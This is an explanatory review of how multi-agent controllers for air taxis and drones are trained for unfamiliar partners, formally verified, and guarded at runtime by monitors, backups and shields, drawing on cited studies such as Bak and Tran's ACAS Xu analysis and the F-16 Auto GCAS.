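Partner-diverse training prepares an agent for partners it has not met. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, a widely used version. Several agents first train by self-play, and the researchers save copies of each at different stages, including early ones that play badly. A new agent then trains with all the frozen copies. When paired with unfamiliar agents and people in a two-player cooking game, the new agent scored higher than one trained only by self-play.

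These partners can still be too similar. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, used a language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. They then trained an agent with these programs and tested it with partners that they had scripted separately. The table gives the average reward with the worst partner over five training runs:

| Task | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | PopGen |
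|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a meeting point | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Collecting food together | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hunting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| Cooking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

The worst case matters more than the average at a merge because one incompatible company could cause most of the conflicts. The gains are large in the two tasks where the older methods failed completely. But the standard deviation for cooking was 44.6, larger than the mean, so some training runs still produced agents that did poorly with their worst partner.

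An agent can also face a new partner and new surroundings at the same time. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both during training and had the agent predict the next state so that it would learn how its partners behave. In a game where two agents must meet at the same goal, this agent scored about twice as much with new partners and new goal positions as one trained by self-play in varied environments. In the cooking game, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of the five alternatives and rated it more adaptable.

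Training an agent with more varied partners does not always help it coordinate with new ones. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the agent trained with the most behaviourally diverse partners in their comparison coordinated worse with strangers. Training with partners from whom the agent could learn to infer what others were doing was more useful. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, agree that greater partner diversity often does not produce reliable results with unseen partners. An assessor should therefore ask for scores with partners kept out of training, since the number or variety of training partners is weak evidence of how well an agent will coordinate with new ones.

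If this training works, the risk level varies less from partner to partner, but the agent may become harder to predict. In the cooking game, the PopGen agent changed roles to suit each partner, so an observer would need to know the partner to predict the agent's next move. Similarly, a taxi that always yields to the nearer taxi is easier to predict than one that adapts to each company whose taxis it meets.

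### Is a predictable system a safe one?

The merging game shows that predictability does not guarantee safety. If every taxi speeds up whenever it is level with another, its choices have zero entropy, but every encounter ends in an unresolved conflict. If the taxis chose by coin toss, half as many encounters would end that way. The rule-based controller is a less artificial example. Engineers specified exactly how it would act, yet it more than quadrupled the estimated collision risk in heavy traffic.

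Regular behaviour can also help an opponent. If one company's taxis always yield to the nearer aircraft, a rival could have its own taxis speed up well before the merge to gain priority. Chiva Gil and colleagues warn that without a common driving convention, makers of autonomous vehicles might exploit each other similarly and compromise safety. An attacker who wants a conflict could use the same knowledge to plan an interception. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) notes that an agent facing an adversary may want to conceal its intentions, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite research that maximises entropy in patrol robots. Neither group tested its predictable agents against an opponent trained to exploit them, so the size of this danger at a merge is unknown. Using random behaviour as a defence would also confuse the cooperative taxis.

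Supporters of predictability can reply that it is valuable mainly because it makes other safety work easier. The best evidence for this concerns planning. When Chiva Gil and colleagues had robots on the corners of a square swap places, the penalty cut the average change in each robot's plan per step by about three quarters. At the lane merge, however, plans changed more with the penalty than without it. The researchers attribute this to predictions that did not follow the road. Another possible reason is that deadlocked vehicles had little to replan.

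Making a policy deterministic removes one source of complexity from verification. A policy that samples its actions could follow any of the $3^{50}$ action sequences in a ten-minute flight, even with no wind or sensor noise, whereas a deterministic policy can follow only one for each starting state and sequence of disturbances. A deterministic network can still be very hard to verify.

Predictable agents are easier to monitor because unusual behaviour stands out more. If a taxi makes the expected choice 95% of the time, and its choices are independent, the probability of two unexpected choices in a row is 1 in 400. Under a 50/50 policy, any particular pair of choices has a probability of 1 in 4, so it is almost useless for detecting unusual behaviour. Even under the 95/5 policy, an alarm triggered by two unexpected choices would go off by chance in about one flight in nine.

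Shared plans allow a more direct check. In *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025), agents repeatedly send forecasts of their future states. A neighbour compares each new forecast with the previous one and lowers its trust in the sender if the two differ by more than a set amount. Renganathan and colleagues support the method with a mathematical analysis and simulations of agents trying to agree on a common value, a much simpler problem than keeping aircraft apart. The check also measures only consistency, so an aircraft that announced a collision course and kept to it would retain its neighbours' full trust.

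## Verifying trained policies before deployment

Formal verification aims to cover every situation in a stated set, including those that simulation never samples. An assessor needs to know how large the set is and how closely the proof's mathematical model matches the taxis that will fly.

### One network, one decision

The simplest problem concerns one decision by one network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by the network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. The network violates the property if some input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$:

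$$\exists x\in X:\ f(x)\in Y.$$

At the merge, $X$ could contain every observation with another taxi 200 to 250 m ahead on the same route, and $Y$ every output that ranks "speed up" highest. (The survey's own example, a robot facing an obstacle, puts the safe outputs in $Y$ by mistake, which would reverse the result.)

$X$ usually contains too many inputs to test one by one, so solver-based search uses the structure of the network instead. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and standard optimisation can find an unsafe input or show that this pattern allows none. The solver works through the patterns and discards large groups of them as soon as it meets a contradiction. An engineer can replay any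 unsafe input the solver finds.

Verification is difficult because a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, on/off patterns. Discarding groups of patterns helps in practice, but the problem is NP-hard. An on/off unit can represent a true/false variable, so it is possible to build a network whose unsafe inputs are exactly the solutions of a logical puzzle. A method that verified every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

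Bound propagation takes a different approach. It pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the output. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two units $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x-0.5)$, and an output $y=h_1-h_2$, which is the score for speeding up. A score above 0.8 is unsafe. The true score never exceeds 0.5, because above $x=0.5$ both units rise together. Simple interval arithmetic ignores this connection and gives a range that is too wide:

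| Range of $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Limits on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The first row is inconclusive, but the other three together prove that the network is safe. This splitting is called branch and bound, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

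The limits prove safety only if they lie wholly outside $Y$. If they lie wholly inside $Y$, every input in the range is unsafe, and if they partly overlap it, the tool has to split the range again. Under the survey's formal definition of this approach, the tool reports a violation only when the limits lie wholly inside $Y$. A result of "no violation" therefore does not prove safety, because the limits may still partly overlap $Y$.

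### Mapping the unsafe inputs

On a set of small control policies, Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of properties grew. They also compared tools on the harder task of finding all the unsafe inputs in $X$ instead of just one. Engineers can use the full set of unsafe inputs to decide where a policy needs more training. The table shows results for a vertical collision avoidance system (VCAS) and for Dubin's rejoin, a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation.

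| Method | Task | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | VCAS | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | VCAS | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | VCAS | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | VCAS | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| PREMAP | Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | Dubin's rejoin | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | Dubin's rejoin | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

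RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration on VCAS, but it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. An input absent from its map may still be unsafe, so the map helps with repairs but cannot certify the rest of $X$. The percentages measure shares of the input region, not how often traffic produces those inputs.

An hour and 46 minutes is acceptable for a check that an operator runs once before deployment. The main obstacle to exact enumeration is memory, which often runs out on larger networks because the method breaks the unsafe region into so many fragments.

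### From one decision to a whole flight

A taxi can pass every one-step check and still end up in a collision. Suppose the property being checked is "never speed up when another taxi is close ahead". A taxi that slows down at each decision always satisfies this property, but it may reach minimum speed while a faster taxi is closing from behind, and then have no way to respond.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found such failures in a well-known benchmark. The prototype advises an uncrewed aircraft when to turn, using 45 networks of about 300 units each. Most earlier work had examined one-step properties, such as whether the network orders a turn when an intruder approaches from directly ahead. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

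1. Divide all the NMAC states into cells by position, speed, heading and previous command. At the coarsest setting there were 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the points where the network would have given the command that leads to the NMAC.
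4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where encounters begin.

The search usually found a path to a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. The original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding. In one encounter, an intruder was catching up from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its way when the network turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. A risk ratio well below 1 can hide such cases because it combines the collisions prevented with the collisions caused.

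Simulation would probably have missed the most extreme cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. The average number of failures per batch was 17 when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In the same-altitude failures that simulation found, the advised aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

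Bak and Tran proved the system safe when they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another near mid-air collision (NMAC). Verification can thus be used to set operating limits as well as to check safety. The proof applies to networks with rounded inputs, so an operator would have to fly that version. It also assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It would not apply if both aircraft followed the networks, because the intruder would manoeuvre too.

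### Model checking and the joint state space

Model checking replaces the real system with a finite list of states and the possible moves between them. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the checker explores every possible execution of the model and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of states that breaks it. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) to ordinary logic. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities. For example,

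$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\Diamond\,\text{NMAC}]$$

means that the probability of ever reaching an NMAC is at most 1%.

Suppose two taxis are level with each other. At each step they separate for good with probability 0.90, stay level with probability 0.08 and have an NMAC with probability 0.02. The probability $x$ of an eventual NMAC satisfies

$$x=0.02+0.08\,x\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx0.022.$$

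A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM solves one equation of this kind for each state. The answer has no sampling error, unlike an average over 30 simulated runs, but it inherits any error in the three probabilities.

Teams are hard to verify because the number of equations grows with the number of joint states. If each taxi can be in 60 positions at 5 speeds, it has 300 states. Two taxis have 90,000 joint states, three have 27 million, and seven have about $2\times10^{17}$. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Every method for teams has to avoid listing all the joint states, and each gives up something to do so.

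### Each taxi passes, the pair fails

Marzari and colleagues propose to verify a cooperative team one agent at a time. In their definition, the team violates a property if

$$\exists i,\ \exists h_i\in\mathcal{H}_i^{*}:\ f_i(h_i,o_i)\in Y,$$

where $f_i$ is the policy of agent $i$, $o_i$ is its observation and $\mathcal{H}_i^{*}$ contains every memory state that its past could have produced. The work grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and analysts can check them in parallel. For networks with memory, working out $\mathcal{H}_i^{*}$ is itself an unsolved problem.

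In the merging game, this definition cannot express separation, because no choice of $Y$ allows the safe pairs of actions and excludes the unsafe ones. Two level taxis are safe if one speeds up and the other slows down, and unsafe if both do the same, so each action is acceptable on its own. If $Y$ forbids speeding up, both taxis can still slow down, and if it forbids slowing down, both can still speed up. Forbidding both actions also rules out the two safe pairs.

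Giving each taxi its own forbidden set solves this only by fixing a convention. If taxi 1 may not speed up, then taxi 2 may not slow down, which leaves only the pair of actions in which taxi 1 gives way. A team that safely used the opposite convention would fail the check. The priority rules discussed earlier are useful here because a rule such as "the taxi farther from the merge slows down" gives each taxi a separation duty that analysts can check on its own. Only the taxis' agreement on which one is farther away would still need a joint check.

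The agent-by-agent definition therefore suits properties that can be checked separately for each agent, such as obeying a speed limit or staying on a route. The survey's open questions include when checks on individual agents are enough to guarantee that the team is safe.

### Seven drones, checked in pairs

Collisions involve two aircraft at a time, so pairs are a natural unit to verify. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) checked teams of three, five and seven simulated drones pair by pair. The drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within 8 cells.

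PRISM cannot read a neural network, so Farooq and Iqbal replace each one with an abstraction:

1. They describe each situation by up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. They train a decision tree for each drone to copy its network, using 100,000 recorded decisions. This is called distillation. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of decisions kept aside for testing. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations managed 78.2%.
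3. They translate the trees into PRISM, turning every question in a tree into a condition on whole numbers. The model follows the tree's choice with a probability measured from data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks another action at random.
4. They check every pair of drones. The other drones in the team appear in the model as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.
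5. They add up the results for the pairs.

The last step relies on the union bound:

$$P(\text{any collision})\le\sum_{i<j}P(i\text{ and }j\text{ collide}).$$

The inequality holds even if collisions in different pairs are related, as long as the probability for each pair is correct. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21.

| Drones | Collision probability per episode, sum over pairs | Comparison | Run time | Memory |
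|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.10% (all three drones in one model) | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.2% (simulated networks) | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 0.41% | 0.38% (simulation) | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

With five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. They failed the requirement for dividing up roles and the one for capturing all three targets, which they did with a probability of 43.8% instead of the required 50%.

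Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. On the three safety properties they compared, the networks were safer than the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for capturing all the targets. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when a drone was within two cells of another, which helps explain why the safety figures were closer.

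Decision trees copied policies much better when agents chose messages from a fixed list than when they sent continuous signals. With continuous signals, the trees agreed with the original policies about 85% of the time, and verification took three to four times as long. For the same reason, air taxis would probably be easier to verify if they announced their intentions from a short list.

Checking pairs keeps the run time manageable, but the union bound gets looser as the team grows. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that ten drones with a collision probability of 0.03% per pair would have a total of 1.35%. They describe this as approaching their 1% limit, though it exceeds that limit. For teams larger than seven or eight drones, they suggest checking groups of nearby drones together.

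### Does the result hold for the networks?

The model checker examined trees, while the drones would fly with networks. To connect the two, Farooq and Iqbal give a transfer bound. A tree and a network behave identically until the first time they disagree. If they disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the probability of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, so

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon=0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2.$$

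A probability cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 4.2 rules nothing out. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulations instead.

A useful bound would need much closer agreement. To keep the total below 1%, $\varepsilon$ could be at most $(0.01-0.003)/200=0.000035$, which means agreement on 99.9965% of decisions. If $\varepsilon$ applies to each drone separately, the requirement rises to 99.9993%, because any of the five could depart from its tree. Allowing the trees 20 levels of questions instead of 15 raised agreement only to 98.3%. Even a perfect score on the 20,000 test decisions would establish only that agreement is at least 99.985%, with 95% confidence.

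Estimating the probabilities for the other drones adds more uncertainty. Farooq and Iqbal put this error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or $21\times0.08=1.68$ points for seven drones. Adding this to the 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, although they state that the total is well below it. The 0.08 may already describe the total error, because it comes from a test in which halving the data changed the overall collision figure by that amount. The sum would then be about 0.49%, though the error could be larger than the shift observed in one test.

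Farooq and Iqbal describe the drones' starting positions as uniformly random on the grid. If five drones were placed independently on 400 cells, two would share a cell at the start in about 2.5% of episodes, eight times the reported collision probability. Some rule must therefore keep the drones apart at the start, and an assessor would need to include it in the operating limits. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results do not cover clustered starts.

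They attribute the 1% limit to FAA advisory circular AC 90-48, but an assessor should check the circular before treating 1% as an official target. That limit would be very lenient for aircraft carrying passengers. If an episode represented ten minutes of flight by five air taxis, a probability of 0.3% would correspond to 360 events per 100,000 flight hours, whereas Chen and colleagues used a target of 0.94 collisions. The comparison is loose because two drones in the same grid cell might not touch.

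The result is best read as a careful simulation study in which one step is an exact calculation. It gives good evidence that these drones rarely collide on this grid, but it does not prove a limit on how often they collide under the networks.

Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability with a range to make the calculation more conservative. They expect this to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, assuming ranges 0.03 to 0.05 wide. But they have a median of only 87 samples per situation. Even for an outcome that never occurred in 87 samples, a 99% range is 0.059 wide, so they would need more data to get the narrower ranges that the 0.8% figure assumes.

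Analysts can also build a conservative abstraction. They divide the possible observations into cells and use bound propagation to list every action that the network might take in each cell. The model checker then assumes the worst action on the list. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies this method directly to the networks of a vertical collision avoidance system with one aircraft and one intruder. The method needs no transfer bound because the list always includes the action the network actually takes. However, large cells produce long lists and pessimistic results, and making the cells smaller brings back state explosion.

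### Verifying a plan before training

Some researchers verify a simplified plan first and then train the agents within it. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on two simulated robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant. The robots must visit each room three times without draining their batteries or spending too long in a high-radiation room.

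The abstract model contains only the rooms, the number of visits, the energy each move uses and the risk of radiation damage. PRISM searches it for a plan that completes the patrol with probability at least 0.80, keeping the battery above 0.35 and the total risk below 0.20. The plan then restricts which moves each robot may try while it learns in a more realistic simulator. Robots that learned without these restrictions needed over 150 practice patrols to complete the task consistently, and their final policy still broke the battery limit. The restricted robots learned faster and stayed within the risk limit throughout.

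Riley and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the abstract model and may fail if the model leaves out something important. The choice of constraints also matters for air traffic. None of their constraints concerns the distance between robots, and a model that records only which room a robot is in could not express such a constraint. A similar plan for the merge could limit how many taxis enter each 200-second window, as Chen and colleagues did, but it could not show that taxis within a window stay apart.

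Riley's later thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), extends the approach to three agents. It also adds ways to reuse earlier learning when the first model turns out to be inaccurate, and to adjust the constraints when the environment changes.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) links the abstract and detailed models more rigorously. In its example, three agents collect flags in a building with security cameras. The problem has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three. An algorithm groups states that share the same relevant facts, such as which flags the agents have collected, and keeps splitting the groups until every move in one model has a counterpart with the same probabilities in the other.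 El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the two models then satisfy the same properties in a restricted form of PCTL.

The restriction matters because the abstract model skips steps in which nothing relevant changes, so the number of steps it takes can differ from the number in the detailed model. At the merge, a proof that the taxi lands without an NMAC would carry over to the detailed model, but a proof that it reaches the corridor within 25 steps would not.

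Finding a safe plan was difficult even in the smaller model. El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans, and only one met all the requirements. Under that plan, a camera had a 29.7% chance of catching the second agent, and the limit was 30%. During training, a shield blocked any action outside the plan. Without the shield, agents broke the plan in 61% of training episodes.

In the final tests, with the shield off, the trained agents stayed within the limits, and cameras caught the second agent in 11.8% of runs. These results are measurements of the networks over repeated runs, not a formal guarantee. The guarantee depends on the shield, so an operator who wanted to rely on it in flight would have to keep the shield on.

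### Agents that combine networks and rules

Research groups led by Alessio Lomuscio and Marta Kwiatkowska study systems in which a neural network interprets the surroundings and conventional rules determine which actions are available. Lomuscio's group published *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) and continued that work in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024). Kwiatkowska's group published *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022). The table compares the size of their systems with that of the systems already described.

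| Work | Largest system | What the formal result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | 2 aircraft, one flying straight | Networks with rounded inputs, within a speed range |
| Farooq and Iqbal | 7 drones, in pairs | Decision trees on a grid |
| Riley and colleagues | 2 robots, 6 rooms | A plan at the level of rooms |
| El Mqirmi and colleagues | 3 agents, 820 million states | A plan that a shield enforces |
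| Akintunde and colleagues | 2 aircraft | A limited number of steps |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | Any number of agents | A model that reduces to a limited number of agents |
| Yan and colleagues | 2 aircraft, 4 seconds | Strategies that the method computes |

Akintunde and colleagues use alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. For example, an assessor could ask whether one company's taxis can avoid an NMAC for the next five steps regardless of how a rival's taxis behave. The method turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program needs a separate 0-or-1 variable for each network unit at each step. In the collision avoidance example, each of the two aircraft has a network of 315 units, so every second of flight adds at least 630 of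 these variables.

Yan and colleagues note that without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, however much computing power is available. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) covers agents whose whole policy is a ReLU network, which is closer to the policies at the merge.

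The number of taxis in a merge is never fixed, and a proof for seven does not automatically hold for eight. Kouvaros and colleagues address this by reducing questions about arbitrarily many agents to questions about a limited number, which existing tools can check. They tested this on a game about sharing guard duty. The result shows that a proof need not grow with the number of agents, but the game is much simpler than continuous flight, where a third taxi can block the manoeuvre that would have resolved a conflict between two.

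Kwiatkowska's group models the interaction as a stochastic game, where the results of moves are partly random and each agent has its own objective, so it is the most natural model for two competing companies. Yan and colleagues apply it to two aircraft that each receive advice from a network every second. Each pilot then chooses an acceleration, and may trust the advice more or less than before. The method works through every possible sequence of choices and searches for an equilibrium.

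When both pilots' trust changes partly at random, a model of two seconds of flight has 251 states, three seconds 3,174 and four seconds 36,639. Building the four-second model took 25 minutes. At that rate of growth, a ten-second model would have almost 90 billion states and still not cover the 12 seconds between decisions at the merge.

The game also assumes that both pilots know the full state. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), an earlier paper on the same kind of model, notes that there are no general methods for computing strategies when agents see only part of the state. The equilibrium describes what two fully informed pilots would do, and a trained network may act differently. An assessor could still use the equilibrium to find encounters where safe cooperation is possible, and then check whether the trained policies achieve it.

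## Guarding the system while it runs

None of the formal proofs covers seven air taxis flying with their own networks. Runtime assurance needs a smaller proof, because engineers leave the network unverified and prove only that the components guarding it work.

### A trusted backup behind the network

Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. A verified component stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, and a small checker tests whether the program has finished on time with the items in the right order. If the test fails, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast program contains errors.

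An aircraft cannot check whether an action is correct in this sense, but it can check whether it could still recover afterwards. This is the principle of the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller, a monitor, a simple trusted backup and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the next state under } u_{\text{des}} \text{ lies in } C_S\\ u_b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

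Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action the network proposes, $u_b$ is the backup's action and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the action the aircraft carries out. $C_S$ is the safe set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish this set from the larger set of states that obey the separation rule now but may be about to break it.

Suppose one air taxi flies at 60 m/s behind another that holds 40 m/s on the same route, and they must stay 150 m apart. The follower can slow down by at most 1 m/s each second, the limit that Choi and colleagues use. Slowing to the leader's speed at that rate takes 20 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 200 m. The safe set therefore starts at a gap of 350 m. At 300 m the follower still meets the 150 m rule, but it will break the rule even if it slows down as fast as it can.

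Often no simple formula describes the safe set. The monitor can then simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the taxis stay separated throughout and end in a state the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as matched speeds. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations cover more situations but are more sensitive to noise.

The safety proof works one step at a time. If a taxi is in the safe set now, either the network's action keeps it there or the backup does, so it is still there at the next step. To rely on this argument, an assessor must establish four things:

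- The taxi starts inside the safe set.
- The backup keeps the taxi inside the set from every state in it.
- The monitor predicts the next state correctly, or errs on the safe side.
- The monitor, switch and backup run on time, even when the network's software fails.

Nothing on this list concerns the network's size, weights or training, so an operator can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages, but they warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

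The four parts need careful checking even when they are simple. In one example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the switching condition is reversed, so the backup would fly the aircraft everywhere except near the boundary of the safe set. A simple backup can also perform badly, as Chen and colleagues' rule-based controller did in heavy traffic.

The merge also rules out some common backups. Air taxis flying on their wings cannot stop, and the model Choi and colleagues use has a minimum speed of 30 m/s. Fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe area instead, but a backup at the merge can only change speed, which makes the safe set smaller.

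### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighter jets since 2014, when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service. The pilot is the unverified controller. A monitor projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. In May 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn.

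The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so they may come from different times. Before the system entered service, test crews recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those had been a random sample of emergencies, the failure rate would be below 0.18% with 95% confidence.

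The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. To find out when a recovery would feel necessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

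Unnecessary interventions matter at the merge even though an automated taxi has no pilot to be annoyed by them, because a taxi that slows down for no reason can create a conflict with the one behind it. Avoiding other taxis is also harder in one respect than keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground, because the other taxis move and each has its own filter.

### What the aviation standard requires

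The standards body ASTM International first approved a standard for this architecture in 2017. It lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. The standard concerns uncrewed aircraft containing a "complex function", meaning any component that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices, which would include a learned policy.

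Every other part must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, ASTM requires an input manager, which checks incoming data for invalid values and for inconsistencies with known physical behaviour. Designers must also measure every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Recommended practices include setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching between the network and the backup.

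Designers must then calculate the system's coverage:

$$D_{\text{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big).$$

$D_{\text{RF}_i}$ is the set of situations that backup $i$ can handle, and $D_{\text{M}_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect the danger. The system covers a situation only if at least one backup can handle it and at least one monitor can detect the danger. For example, a taxi that has lost its radio link might still have room to slow down, but its monitor cannot detect the conflict, so the situation is not covered. The standard allows operation only in covered situations, so the coverage becomes part of the operating limits.

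ASTM wrote the standard for a single runtime assurance system, but it can also apply to several if they do not compete to control the same output. The merge meets this condition because each filter controls only its own taxi. The filters can still affect one another, though. When one slows its taxi, the taxi behind must respond, and that taxi's filter may have been about to speed it up. An assessor would therefore need evidence of how the filters act together, as well as evidence that each one complies.

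### Shields built from logical rules

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm generates from a logical rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, such as $\Box\,\neg\text{NMAC}$, "there is never a near mid-air collision".
2. They build a finite model of how the agents can move.
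3. An algorithm deletes every state that breaks the rule. It then deletes every state from which no choice of actions is certain to avoid the deleted ones, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. During training or flight, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a deleted state.

Suppose two taxis are each two cells from the merge, and each can move one or two cells per step. They collide if they arrive on the same step. A centralised shield sees both proposed moves and judges them together:

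| | Taxi 2 moves one cell | Taxi 2 moves two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 1 moves one cell | Blocked: both must arrive on the next step | Allowed |
| Taxi 1 moves two cells | Allowed | Blocked: both arrive now |

The top-left cell shows why the algorithm repeats its deletions. If both taxis move one cell, they don't collide on this step, but each is then one cell from the merge, and every possible next move makes them arrive there together.

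A centralised shield must receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. Its model also grows with the number of joint states, so it has the same state explosion problem as model checking. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by dividing the joint state space among several shields, each responsible for the agents in its part. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a centralised shield into individual shields that work without communication.

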